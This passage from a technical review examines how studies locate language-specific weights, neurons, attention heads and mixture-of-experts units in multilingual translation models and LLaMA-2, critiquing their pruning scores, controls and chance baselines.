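| They cancel each other out | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, the loss is 0 if at least one weight remains and 5 if both are deleted. Deleting either weight alone is harmless, so no score based only on single deletions can show that the pair is essential. In the second row, both weights equal 1 and the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². In the third, the weights equal 1 and −1 and the loss is (w₁ + w₂)².

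Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, designed a pruning method around these interactions. They start from the same curvature approximation as Optimal Brain Damage, but keep the terms that link one weight with another. For two deleted weights, the loss changes by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} h_{ii}\theta_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} h_{jj}\theta_j^2 + h_{ij}\theta_i\theta_j$$

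where h_ij measures how much the slope of one weight changes when the other changes. In the second row of the table, h_ij is 2, and the last term adds 2 to the individual effects. In the third row it subtracts 2.

Deleting a thousand weights involves a thousand individual effects and 499,500 pairwise interactions. If each individual effect is 1 and each interaction adds 0.01, the interactions raise the total from 1,000 to nearly 6,000. If each interaction is equally likely to add or subtract 0.01, they typically change the total by only about 7. Interactions therefore matter most when they change the total in the same direction. This seems more likely for weights chosen because they all affect Zulu translation than for weights chosen at random, so adding up their sensitivities may well underestimate the damage.

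Elaborate importance scores often do little better than magnitude pruning, and Yu and colleagues suspect this is because the scores ignore interactions between weights. Their method repeatedly swaps a pruned weight for an unpruned one if the swap lowers the predicted loss. At high pruning levels, it selected weights better than the methods they compared it with. But it still relies on curvature near the trained values, so it cannot detect the pair in the first row, where deleting one weight changes nothing and the curvature is zero.

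An alternative is to remove a few weights, measure the importance of the rest again, and repeat. Pochinkov and Schoots did this because a backup part of a model often takes over when another part is missing. Recomputing importance at each step worked slightly better than removing a fixed share at once. *AfriNLLB* (2026), which compressed a translation model for African languages, removed whole decoder layers one at a time and measured translation quality before choosing the next. This gave better results than removing layers from the middle of the stack.

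Recomputing the sensitivities in each round is feasible even for 242 million weights. Ten rounds with 500 batches in each of eight languages take 40,000 backward passes, fewer than the 100,000 steps allowed for training the model. However, after the first round, the scores describe a model that has already been pruned, and a weight may rank high only because the weights that could have replaced it are gone. One-shot pruning chooses less accurately which weights to remove, but all its scores refer to the original model.

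Redundancy also affects the shape of the pruning curve. *ROSE* (2026) describes how methods that adjust the remaining weights to make up for each removal have fewer weights left to compensate with as pruning goes on. A model without such adjustment can also run out of redundant weights. If BLEU falls steeply near the end of Xu and colleagues' pruning order, the cause could be that the last weights are specific to a language or that they are the last ones left.

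### Testing every language after each deletion

A stronger test starts with an intact model and removes a small group of weights at the top of one language's ranking. It then measures the damage in all eight languages. For translation into English, it could work like this:

1. Score all the languages on translations of the same sentences, and keep other sentences for testing.
2. Rank the weights for Zulu, excluding embeddings and weights of low Zulu sensitivity.
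3. Set the top 0.1% to zero and translate the test sentences from all eight languages.
4. Restore the weights, and instead delete a random group of the same size with the same number of weights from each matrix and similar sensitivities.
5. Repeat the random deletion 19 times with different groups.
6. Do the same for the other seven languages, and then for smaller and larger deletions.

If the Zulu ranking is no better than chance, the deletion based on it has only a 5% probability of being the most selective of the 20. With eight languages, each deletion size requires 160 pruned models and 1,280 translated test sets, but no training.

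The random groups have to match the chosen weights because the choice of control can change the result considerably. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed 3% of each weight matrix in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2. Perplexity on Arabic was 6.771 beforehand, 6.772 after removing the least important weights and 7.895 after removing random ones. Almost any set of moderately important weights will seem unusually important when compared with the least important ones.

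The experimenter also has to decide whether controls should match a chosen weight's average sensitivity or its sensitivity on the target language. Suppose a chosen weight has a sensitivity of 0.08 on Zulu and 0.01 on each of the other seven languages, so its average is about 0.019. Compared with pruning that weight, pruning a control with a sensitivity of 0.019 on every language should harm Zulu less and the other languages more. Pruning a control with 0.08 on every language should harm Zulu about as much and the others far more. Matching the average is the better default because it keeps the total expected damage similar, but matching the Zulu sensitivity is useful for checking whether pruning the chosen weight really does less harm to the other languages.

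The invented results below are BLEU losses, with the average loss from matched random deletions in parentheses. The starting scores are 28 BLEU for Zulu, 35 for Swahili and 8 for Wolof.

| Deleted weights | Loss on Zulu | Loss on Swahili | Loss on Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the Zulu ranking | 9.0 (1.5) | 0.8 (1.8) | 0.3 (0.5) |
| Top of the Swahili ranking | 7.5 (7.0) | 8.0 (8.3) | 2.1 (2.0) |
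| Top of the Wolof ranking | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.1) | 0.2 (0.2) |

The Zulu deletion lowers Zulu's score by 7.5 BLEU more than a random deletion does, and it lowers the other two languages' scores slightly less than a random deletion does. This selectivity would be good evidence that the ranking identifies weights the model uses mainly for Zulu.

Deleting the weights ranked highest for Swahili harms all three languages by similar proportions. Swahili loses 23% of its starting BLEU, Zulu 27% and Wolof 26%. Swahili's absolute loss is the largest in its row because it started with the highest score. Deleting random weights of similar sensitivity does the same damage, so the ranking has found important weights but not Swahili-specific ones.

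Reading down a column partly avoids the problem of comparing languages with different starting scores. Zulu loses 9.0 BLEU when its own weights are deleted and 7.5 when Swahili's are. The random losses of 1.5 and 7.0 show that the Swahili deletion removed weights that were much more important overall, and that nearly all of its effect on Zulu was general damage.

Deleting the weights chosen for Wolof has no effect. The model may have no weights that serve mainly Wolof, but the chosen weights may also be too unimportant, or other weights may be able to replace them. Deleting more weights would help distinguish these explanations, if the random groups were enlarged to match. Wolof's BLEU score is also only 8, which leaves little room to measure a drop. The model's loss on the reference translations would reveal smaller changes.

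Pochinkov and Schoots' experiment on computer code shows that a ratio score can find deletions that mainly affect one kind of text, at least when deleting neurons. They pruned 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and measured accuracy at predicting the next token. In a language model with 6.7 billion weights, they could reduce accuracy on code by about 80% while reducing accuracy on general text by 20%. They also pruned neurons at random as a baseline, but didn't match these to the selected neurons in importance.

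Similar abilities were harder to separate. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well than removing code while keeping general text. Zulu, Swahili and the four other Benue-Congo languages may also be hard to separate, so deleting weights to remove Zulu could spare Wolof but still harm Swahili. This would be visible only in the results for each language, because an average over the other seven would mix the two effects.

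## Sub-networks, neurons, attention heads and experts as cross-checks

Other researchers have searched translation models for language-specific parts using different scores and units, from single weights to blocks of 33.6 million weights. Some divide the model between languages and then train it further, so their method may have caused some of the specialisation they measure. Others measure a finished model or remove parts of it without retraining, which is closer to what Xu and colleagues did.

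### A separate mask for each translation direction

Lin and colleagues developed LaSS, which gives each translation direction its own sub-network within one shared model:

1. Train an ordinary multilingual model on all directions.
2. Fine-tune a copy of it on one direction, such as English to German.
3. Prune the smallest weights of the copy and record the remaining ones as the mask for that direction.
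4. Do the same for every other direction, always starting from the model in step 1.
5. Train the model from step 1 further, with one direction per batch, and update only the weights in that direction's mask.

To translate from English to German, the finished model uses only the weights in the English-to-German mask. The masks overlap, so many weights serve several directions. Embeddings, normalisation weights and the output projection have no masks and serve every direction.

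Step 3 relies on fine-tuning to enlarge the weights that matter for a direction and shrink the others. But magnitude is a cruder measure than sensitivity, because a weight that was already large will usually stay in the mask whichever direction the copy was trained on.

The main test covered 18 languages, each translated to and from English, with 11,000 to 37 million sentence pairs per language. Each mask kept 70% of the weights. The table shows a standard "base" Transformer's average BLEU, grouped by the amount of training text.

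| | Under 1 million pairs | 1 to 10 million | Over 10 million | All 36 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 16.7 | 18.8 | 25.3 | 20.4 |
| Change with LaSS | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| Change with random masks | −2.2 | −2.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 |

In a larger model, LaSS gained only 0.6 BLEU and random masks lost 1.6. Interference should be worst in small models and for languages with plenty of data, so the pattern of gains fits the view that separate masks reduce interference.

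The random masks are a weak control for language-specificity. A LaSS mask drops the smallest 30% of weights, whereas a random mask drops 30% regardless of size. Random masks would therefore do worse even if no weight in the model were specific to a language. A fairer control would keep the LaSS masks but assign them to the wrong directions, for example by training English to German with the mask for English to Finnish. A single magnitude mask for all directions would also show how much of the gain comes from pruning and further training alone.

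With LaSS, Lin and colleagues added Arabic and Italian to the larger model by training only the new directions' sub-networks. These reached the quality of a dedicated model within a few hundred steps, and the existing directions hardly got worse. Updating all the weights instead made the existing directions much worse.

For zero-shot translation, where a language pair has no training data and therefore no mask, Lin and colleagues combined masks from other pairs. For French to Chinese, they used the encoder mask for French to English and the decoder mask for English to Chinese, and BLEU rose from 5.5 to 32.0. This was the largest gain among 30 zero-shot directions, which improved by 8.3 on average. French to German rose only from 2.9 to 7.5.

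The shared model had often produced the wrong language, for example by translating French into English when the target was Chinese. According to language-detection software, the share of French-to-Chinese output that was in Chinese rose from 4.9% to 31.3%. A BLEU score of 32.0 would be unlikely if the share were really that low, so the software probably failed to recognize many Chinese sentences.

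Swapping the masks shows that French-to-Chinese translation depended much more on the decoder mask than on the encoder mask. It still scored around 30.5 to 30.9 with encoder masks from other languages, but only 7.1 to 12.3 with decoder masks for other target languages. The decoder mask seems to act as a second language token, indicating which language to produce. But the last stage of training used these masks, so the drop does not show that the original model stored its knowledge of Chinese in the weights the Chinese decoder mask selects.

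### How much overlap to expect by chance

To compare two masks, Lin and colleagues count the weights that both keep and divide by the number that the first one keeps:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(M_1, M_2) = \frac{\|M_1 \cap M_2\|_0}{\|M_1\|_0}$$

Here ‖·‖₀ is the number of ones in a mask. They also applied the formula to a smaller model covering English and eight other languages, trained on 89,000 to 169,000 sentence pairs per language from the IWSLT collection of transcribed talks. The model's masks keep 30% of the weights.

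Two random masks that each keep 30% overlap by 30%, because every weight in the first has a 30% chance of being in the second. For masks that keep 70%, like those in the test with 18 languages, the chance level is 70%. An overlap of 75% would be high in the smaller model and unremarkable in the larger one. To put different masks on the same scale, one can subtract the share kept, k, and divide by the largest possible excess:

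$$\frac{\mathrm{Sim} - k}{1 - k}$$

The real baseline is higher than k because all the masks come from the same starting model. Suppose 25% of the weights are so large that they survive any fine-tuning, and each direction fills the remaining 5% at random from the other 75%. Two masks then share 25% of all weights from the first group and about 0.33% from the second. Their overlap is 25.33 / 30, or 84%, even though the languages had no influence on either mask.

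The differences between overlaps are therefore more informative than their absolute levels. Lin and colleagues found more overlap between related languages, such as Spanish and Italian, than between unrelated ones, such as Spanish and Hebrew. This held when both directions were out of English or both were into English, but not when one was out of English and the other into it. For example, English to Dutch need not share more weights with Dutch to English than with English to German. Chiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in attention heads, with low correlations between translation into and out of English.

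He, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Gradual Pruning for Language-Specific Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, reported mask overlaps for the same eight languages using a different pruning method. Overlaps ranged from 47.2% for Polish and Farsi to 55.4% for Spanish and Italian when translating out of English, and from 53.9% to 62.5% when translating into English. If these masks kept 40% of the weights, as in the best-performing setting, the overlap expected by chance is 40%, and the rescaled overlaps out of English are only 12% to 26%.

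He et al. built a family tree from the mask overlaps and considered it a close match with the real one. However, they counted Farsi as a relative of Arabic and Hebrew, although it is an Indo-European language like Spanish and German. For translation from English, Farsi's mask overlapped with Arabic's by 52.2% and with those of the five European languages by 47.2% to 47.9%. Farsi and Arabic share a script and many words, which could explain the higher overlap better than ancestry does. The tree supports the weaker claim that languages with similar text get similar masks.

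Overlaps, like correlations, need a ceiling and a floor for comparison. Fine-tuning the model twice on the same translation direction, with the sentences in a different order each time, would give the ceiling, and fine-tuning two copies on different random mixtures of all the languages would give the floor.

### Disagreement over how to choose a mask

He et al. raised two objections to LaSS. First, magnitude is a poor guide to a weight's importance when the model has already been trained for another purpose, because a weight's size still mostly reflects the earlier training. Second, removing many weights in one step after fine-tuning can delete important ones, with no chance to correct the mistake.

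Their remedy prunes during fine-tuning and scores each weight by the sum of its value times its slope over all training steps, with the sign reversed:

$$S_i = -\sum_{t} g_i^{(t)}\, \theta_i^{(t)}$$

If a weight is 0.5 and the slope of the loss is −0.2, training increases the weight and this step adds 0.1 to its score. If the slope is +0.2, training shrinks the weight towards zero and the step subtracts 0.1. Xu and colleagues' sensitivity would be 0.1 in both cases. The signed sum therefore measures whether fine-tuning tends to make a weight larger, not how much the loss would change if the weight were removed.

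The share of weights removed rises from zero to a target R over T steps. After t steps it is

$$R_t = R\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)^3\right]$$

When the target is to prune 60% of the model's weights, 52.5% are already pruned halfway through. A pruned weight can return if its score recovers.

Changing either the score or the schedule was enough to more than triple the gain on the eight languages, where the shared model averaged 26.74 BLEU:

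| | Pruned in one step | Pruned gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights removed | +0.50 (LaSS) | +1.68 |
| Lowest signed sums removed | +1.73 | +2.06 |

On the larger collection of 18 languages, LaSS gained 0.85 BLEU and the full method gained 1.41. These results make it less clear that each language has only one sub-network to find. If the four methods choose very different masks for Dutch and three of them work about equally well, there are probably many workable ways to divide the weights. Comparing the methods' masks for the same translation direction would settle this.

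Huo, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Consistency-based Parameter Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, objected that LaSS prunes the same percentage for every language and that someone has to find this percentage by trial and error. Their method, CaPA, starts from LaSS's weight rankings but adjusts the size of each sub-network during training. It compares a language's gradient with the average gradient of the other languages. The cosine between the two, C, is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they conflict. The initial share of weights to prune for language l is

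$$R_l = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{2}{1 + e^{-50\,(C_l - 0.03)}}\right)$$

A language with a cosine of 0.03 or more keeps all its weights. A language at 0.02 loses 24% of them, and one at zero loses 64%. The method recalculates these shares after every pass through the data, starting from the previous ones.

CaPA beat LaSS by 0.39 to 0.78 BLEU in all six comparisons, which covered translation into and out of English for two sets of eight languages and one of six. Choosing a separate size for each module of the network made little further difference, from 0.24 BLEU worse to 0.08 better. Huo and colleagues suspect that some module sizes changed too abruptly for stable training.

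It is unclear which languages need larger sub-networks. He et al. guessed that high-resource languages do, because they have more to learn. Huo et al. found that the gradients of high-resource languages agree less with the average, so their rule tends to give these languages smaller sub-networks. In either case, the size reflects a decision about how to train the model, not the number of weights that were already specific to a language.

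Tan, Wu and Monz (2024), in *Neuron Specialization*, raised a more basic objection to all three methods, which is that fine-tuning on one language may create the sub-network that pruning then finds. They cite earlier work in which different random seeds led to different sub-networks. They also had trouble reproducing LaSS's results, even with the original code and settings. The table lists the reported gains, averaged over directions into and out of English.

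| Experimenters | Training data | Gain from LaSS |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Eight languages, IWSLT | +1.6 |
| He and colleagues | The same | +0.5 |
| Tan and colleagues | The same, with different test sentences | +0.5 |
| Huo and colleagues | Eight diverse languages, TED talks | +0.4 |
| Lin and colleagues | 18 languages, WMT | +1.2 |
| He and colleagues | Nearly the same | +0.85 |
| Tan and colleagues | 30 languages | +0.5 |

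LaSS helps on average, but by less than originally reported. With 30 languages, it raised BLEU by 1.5 in high-resource directions and lowered it by 1.0 in low-resource ones.

### Neurons assigned to language pairs

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, divided neurons instead of weights. They define a neuron as a single output of a module, in attention as well as feed-forward layers. They scored each neuron for each language pair with the first-order estimate, applied to the neuron's output instead of a weight.

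The 90% of neurons in each layer with the highest average importance become general neurons, which serve all language pairs. Each remaining neuron serves only the pairs for which its importance exceeds 0.7 times its highest importance for any pair. If a neuron scores 0.010 for English to Romanian, 0.008 for Romanian to Italian and 0.005 for Italian to English, the cut-off is 0.007, so the neuron serves only the first two pairs. The model then trains further on all pairs, and the neurons that don't serve the current pair are set to zero.

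On eight directions between English, Italian, Romanian and Dutch, average BLEU rose from 28.87 to 30.12. Scoring neurons only by the size of their output, without any gradient, gave 29.89. On translation from English into twelve languages, this simpler score gained 0.40 BLEU, compared with 0.32 for the gradient-based score. The results therefore support dividing the neurons more than they support any particular way of scoring them.

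Xie and colleagues chose the 90% figure. They also tried 80% and 95%, which gave slightly lower BLEU. Ranking by average importance can put specialised neurons in the general group. A neuron that scores 0.08 for one pair and zero for seven others has the same average as one that scores 0.01 for all eight. The neurons left for individual pairs are the least important on average, and may not be the most specific.

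Xie and colleagues tested the division by erasing neurons from the finished model without retraining. Erasing a random 20% of the general neurons lowered every pair's score by about 15 to 20 BLEU. Erasing a random half of one pair's own neurons greatly reduced that pair's score and lowered the other pairs' scores only slightly.

The model was trained with its neurons already divided among language pairs, so the selective damage is partly built in. A pair that does not use a neuron already runs with that neuron at zero, so erasing it cannot affect that pair. The slight damage to other pairs must come from neurons that several pairs share. The test does show that the assigned neurons had become important for their own pair. Testing whether they were specialised before the division would require the same erasure in the original shared model.

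The comparison with general neurons is also uneven, because a fifth of the general neurons is 18% of all neurons, whereas half of one language pair's own neurons is at most 5%. Some of the difference in damage would come from removing more neurons, whichever ones they were.

### Heads, experts and neurons in finished models

In *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) examined a model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. They left its weights unchanged and tested all five languages on translations of the same 2,137 sentences, so neither retraining nor subject matter could affect the comparison.

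They first described each head by its attention pattern, for example by how strongly it concentrates on a single token. The heads that stood out were the same for all five languages. They then ranked the heads by a slower but more direct method:

1. Switch off one head, translate the development set and record the BLEU score.
2. Do this for every head in turn, and permanently remove the one whose absence does the least damage.
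3. Repeat with the remaining heads until none are left.

Ranking the 96 encoder heads this way requires translating the test set 4,656 times per language, but the ranking can account for heads that can substitute for each other.

Kim and colleagues could remove about 30% of the attention heads with little loss of BLEU, and most of the important heads were again the same for every language. They found no statistically significant difference between removing heads by a language's own ranking and by a common one, except in some cases with the slower method. A few heads varied greatly in importance between languages. One head connecting the decoder to the encoder was among the least important for Korean but quite important for the four European languages. Switching off only this head raised BLEU by 0.03 for Korean and lowered it by up to 0.5 for the others.

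That last result is small, but it comes from a selective deletion in an unmodified model. It separates four European languages from Korean but does not isolate any single language. The shared target language may also hide differences in the decoder.

Mixture-of-experts models have much larger units. These models replace some feed-forward layers with sets of alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small gating network chooses which experts process each token. The largest version of NLLB-200 has 54.5 billion weights and 12 expert layers. Each of these layers has 128 experts, and the gate chooses two of them per token.

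Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2023), in *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, translated development sentences and recorded how often the gate ranked each expert first and how much weight the expert then received. They kept the highest-scoring experts and removed the others without retraining. The table shows chrF++ scores on 53 languages with about 80% of the experts removed. This metric runs from 0 to 100 and compares sequences of characters and words with a reference translation. The last row is a smaller NLLB model that has an ordinary feed-forward layer wherever the large model has experts.

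| | All directions | Between high-resource languages | Between very low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,536 experts | 36.81 | 45.41 | 26.95 |
| 288 experts, chosen for each language | 36.61 | 45.35 | 26.62 |
| The same 288 experts for all languages | 35.34 | 43.20 | 26.84 |
| Model without experts | 35.81 | 44.18 | 26.47 |

The third row is a better control than random masks because it keeps the same number of experts and also chooses them by importance. The only difference is whether the experts are chosen by language, which adds 1.27 points on average. So the unmodified model uses different experts for different languages. Between very low-resource languages, however, the common selection did slightly better. When Koishekenov and colleagues removed only half of the experts, a common selection worked for all languages without loss.

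They also compared the experts selected for twelve directions between English, French, Urdu, Asturian and Korean. They measured overlap as the number of experts two directions share divided by the number that either of them uses. This measure, called Jaccard similarity or intersection over union, has a different chance level from LaSS's formula. Two random selections that each keep a share k have an expected value of about

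$$\frac{k}{2-k}$$

which is 0.14 for the 25% of experts kept in this comparison. It would be somewhat higher if some layers keep more experts than others.

| Directions compared | Overlap in the encoder | Overlap in the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Same source language | 1.00 | Depends on the targets |
| Different source languages | 0.33 to 0.48 | Depends on the targets |
| Same target language | Depends on the sources | 0.55 to 0.87 |
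| Different target languages | Depends on the sources | 0.13 to 0.39 |

The encoder value is 1.00 because NLLB-200 gives the target language only to the decoder, so the encoder processes a French sentence identically whatever the target. In the decoder, English and Korean outputs share no more experts than two random selections would, while French and Asturian, which are closely related, share the most. But Urdu and Korean, which are unrelated, share almost as many, with values of up to 0.37.

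How often the gate uses an expert does not measure how much translation depends on it. A direct test of selectivity would be to translate into French with the experts chosen for Korean, and vice versa.

Tan and colleagues looked for specialised neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers, without changing the model first. Their model has 439 million weights and translates between English and 30 languages from five families. A feed-forward neuron with the ReLU function outputs zero when inactive and a positive number when active. For each translation direction, they counted how many development sentences activated each neuron at least once. They then selected neurons in each layer, starting with the most frequently active, until the selected neurons accounted for 95% of all activations in that layer.

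In the first decoder layer, the selected neurons overlapped more between languages of the same family. Arabic and Hebrew overlapped strongly despite their different scripts. Maltese, a relative of Arabic, also overlapped with the Romance languages, from which it has borrowed many words. As with Farsi, neuron overlap seems to follow similarity between texts, whether that similarity comes from ancestry or borrowing.

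Counting sentences instead of tokens makes the measure coarse. If activations are independent, a neuron that is active on only 10% of tokens is active at least once in about 96% of 30-token sentences, so it would score almost as high as one that is always active. An active neuron may also contribute little to the translation if its outgoing weights are small.

Tan and colleagues then trained the model further while restricting each translation direction to its selected neurons. They masked only the incoming weights of the feed-forward neurons and left the attention weights shared across directions. Average BLEU rose from 27.7 to 29.0, with gains of 1.6 for high-resource languages and 1.2 for low-resource ones. Repeating the training with other random seeds gave average gains of 1.2 and 1.3. Further training without masks raised BLEU by 0.1, and training with random masks lowered it by 0.2.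 Finding the neurons took five minutes, compared with 33 hours of fine-tuning for LaSS.

The control without masks rules out extra training as the explanation. The random masks have the same weakness as those in LaSS, because they remove more active neurons as well as less active ones. However, the neurons came from an unmodified model, so fine-tuning on one language cannot have created the overlaps between related languages.

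### Which layers and modules are language-specific

Three of the studies compare layers at different depths. They agree about the decoder's feed-forward layers and give three different answers for the encoder's.

| Study | Unit | Most specific feed-forward layers, encoder | Most specific feed-forward layers, decoder | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Single weight | Middle | Top | Mostly the top and bottom layers |
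| Xie and colleagues | Module output | Top | Top | Almost entirely shared |
| Tan and colleagues | Feed-forward neuron | Bottom | Top | Not examined |

One would expect languages to differ at the top of the decoder, because it prepares the choice of the next token and languages mostly use different tokens. The agreement is therefore more credible but less interesting, since part of it may reflect vocabulary, as with the embeddings.

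The studies may disagree about the encoder because they compare different things. Tan and colleagues compare source languages in the encoder, and their finding that overlap increases with depth fits the idea that an encoder gradually turns different languages into a common representation. In Xie and colleagues' model, the encoder's input includes the target-language token, so the upper encoder layers can begin to prepare for a particular target language, as Chiang and colleagues suspected in their own models. Lin and colleagues derive their masks from separately fine-tuned copies, so the masks could partly reflect where fine-tuning changes the weights most.

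The position of that token may also explain another contradiction. Xie and colleagues got their worst results when they assigned encoder neurons by source language and decoder neurons by target language, instead of by language pair. Koishekenov and colleagues found that choosing experts by language worked as well as choosing them by pair (36.61 and 36.59 chrF++, respectively). In NLLB-200, the encoder has no information about the target language, so choosing its experts by pair has no benefit.

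Overlaps at different depths are also hard to compare if the number of selected units varies. In Tan and colleagues' method, a layer in which activity is evenly spread needs more neurons to reach 95% than one in which a few neurons account for most of it. If 80% of a layer's neurons are selected at random for each of two languages, the expected intersection over union is 0.67. At 60%, it is 0.43. A rise in overlap from one layer to the next could therefore mean that the languages share more or only that each uses more neurons. Dividing each overlap by its chance level would help distinguish these explanations.

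The studies also differ on whether attention or feed-forward layers are more language-specific. In Xie and colleagues' model, nearly all attention neurons ended up serving every language pair, and the feed-forward neurons became more specialised with depth. Experiments by He and colleagues found the opposite. Giving languages separate masks only in attention raised BLEU by 1.22, while doing so only in the feed-forward layers raised it by 0.49.

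Part of the difference comes from size. Each decoder layer has two attention blocks, so He and colleagues' model has about 18.9 million attention weights and 12.6 million feed-forward weights. That is a ratio of 1.5, while the gains differ by a factor of 2.5.

More importantly, Xie and colleagues measured which neurons currently matter more for some pairs than for others, while He and colleagues measured where languages benefit from separate weights. If all languages use the same attention weights but each would do better with different values, attention would look fully shared by the first measure and still show the largest gain by the second. Interference is most likely in weights that matter to many languages, so a gain from separate masks is poor evidence that a module was language-specific to begin with.

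Comparisons between encoder and decoder are somewhat more consistent. In NLLB-200, languages had less in common in the decoder, and each direction needed far fewer experts there. When Koishekenov and colleagues kept a quarter of all experts, using a common threshold to set the split between encoder and decoder, the average direction kept 335 in the encoder and 49 in the decoder. LaSS's zero-shot translation also depended mainly on the decoder mask. But Tan and colleagues found the same gain of 1.0 BLEU whether they restricted neurons in only the encoder or only the decoder.

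### How the unit affects the answer

A large unit can look shared even if it contains many language-specific weights. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 equally important weights, of which 950 serve all languages and 50 serve only Zulu. If their effects simply add up, the neuron is 1,000 / 950 times as important for Zulu as for the other languages, which gives it a specificity score of only 0.05. Searching by neuron would therefore miss the 50 perfectly specific weights that searching by weight would find. An attention head with 131,000 weights can contain even more language-specific weights and still look shared, which may be one reason Kim and colleagues found so few language-specific heads.

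NLLB-200's experts are about 250 times as large as such a head and still differ clearly between languages, so size is not the only factor. The gate can send Korean tokens to one expert and French tokens to another, which lets each expert specialise without affecting the rest, whereas an attention head processes every token of every language. Units that the model can switch on and off for each token therefore seem more likely to specialise than units that are always in use, although no study has compared the two in the same model.

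Much of the uncertainty about units could be resolved with the gradients that Xu and colleagues already compute. To estimate the effect of deleting a whole group of weights U, such as a neuron or a head, one adds the products of weight and slope before taking the absolute value:

$$S(U, b_l) \approx \Big|\sum_{i \in U} \theta_i\, g_i\Big|$$

One backward pass per batch would give scores for weights, neurons and heads in the same model and on the same text. If the upper decoder layers scored as the most language-specific for all three units, the choice of unit would not explain the result. If the most language-specific layers differed between weights and heads, that would show that at least some of the disagreement between these studies comes from the choice of unit and not from their models or languages.

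## Deleting one language's weights in large language models

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues deleted the weights that ranked highest for one language from an otherwise intact LLaMA-2 model and tested every language. None of the translation studies did this. Zhang and colleagues used the same sensitivity score as Xu and colleagues, and measured the model's perplexity on ordinary text in each language. Predicting the next word of a Russian text involves both reading and writing Russian, so a rise in Russian perplexity doesn't show whether translation from Russian, into Russian or in both directions would suffer.

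### Deletions for six languages

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 further on Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese separately, adding up each weight's sensitivity during training. For each language, they selected the top 1% of weights outside the embeddings and excluded any also selected for another language. They then set one language's remaining weights to zero in LLaMA-2 and measured perplexity in 11 languages.

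Deleting the Russian set from the 7-billion-weight version raised perplexity from 12.1 to 41.4 in Russian and from 9.4 to 22.6 in Ukrainian, but only from 17.1 to 17.9 in Spanish. The table shows perplexity after each of the six deletions as a multiple of the intact model's, because raw perplexities are hard to compare between languages when the tokenizer splits some of them into smaller pieces.

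| Deleted set | Arabic | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Korean | Vietnamese | Hardest-hit language outside the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 19.94 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.09 | Persian, 6.67 |
| Spanish | 1.06 | 3.78 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.06 | Italian, 1.82 |
| Russian | 1.04 | 1.05 | 3.43 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | Ukrainian, 2.40 |
| Chinese | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 | Japanese, 1.18 |
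| Korean | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 2.64 | 1.06 | Japanese, 1.38 |
| Vietnamese | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 4.78 | Persian, 1.11 |

Zhang and colleagues report only one control for these deletions, which was to delete the weights that ranked lowest for the same language. That left Russian perplexity almost unchanged, at 12.1, but nearly any other set of weights would look important by comparison.

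The other languages' sets in the table are a better control, because the same procedure chose all six sets. Deleting any one of those five raises Russian perplexity by only 6 to 14%, whereas deleting Russian's own set more than triples it. The other five languages show the same pattern, though the margin is much smaller for Chinese. The weights' general importance cannot explain this. However, the sets may differ in size once the overlaps are removed, so the table doesn't show that Arabic has more specialised weights than Chinese.

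Using more text improved the selection of weights. When the Russian set was selected using 10,000 samples instead of 100,000, deleting it raised Russian perplexity only to 28.9. Deleting any of the six sets did more damage to its own language when the set was selected using the larger sample, while the damage to unrelated languages hardly changed in most cases. This would be expected if the smaller sample gave noisier scores.

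The damage to Ukrainian, Persian and Italian depends partly on the overlap rule, which excludes from each language's set only the weights it shares with the other five chosen languages. The "Russian" set therefore consists of weights that matter for Russian and less for Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese. If Ukrainian had been one of the chosen languages, the rule would also have excluded the weights Russian shares with it, and deleting the rest might have done much less harm. Persian's losses show again that two languages can share specialised parts without common ancestry.

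English was also not one of the six languages. Deleting the Arabic set lowered accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in English, from 42.5% to 39.3%, and deleting the Vietnamese set lowered it to 39.7%. The sets may therefore include some weights that the model uses for English.

Zhang and colleagues also tested exam questions in Arabic, leaving out those whose correct answer was option A. Accuracy fell from 25.6% to 1.5% when they deleted the Arabic set and was 26.7% when they deleted the Vietnamese set. The original 25.6% is about what guessing among four options would give. Over all the questions, deleting the Arabic set raised the average probability of option A from 0.36 to 0.64. The deletion therefore mainly made the model choose A, so these accuracies are weaker evidence than the perplexities.

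### Weights that every language needs

To find weights that all languages share, Zhang and colleagues added up the scores from all six languages and deleted the top 3% of each matrix. Perplexity rose above 40,000 in all 11 languages. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so even a model that considered every token equally likely would have a lower perplexity, at 32,000. This time they included a random control, and deleting a random 3% raised perplexity by only 11 to 17%. Similarly, removing the most sensitive 10% of weights from Xu and colleagues' translation model brought BLEU close to zero.

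A second experiment makes it unlikely that these weights contain the model's knowledge of language. Zhang and colleagues deleted the top 1% and then trained the model on Chinese text only, either letting the deleted weights change again or keeping them at zero.

| | Chinese perplexity | English perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked 1% deleted instead, no training | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| Top 1% deleted, no training | 254,772,480 | 4,244,070 |
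| After 2,000 Chinese samples, deleted weights free to change | 6.1 | 14.4 |
| After 2,000 Chinese samples, deleted weights kept at zero | 674 | 158,431 |
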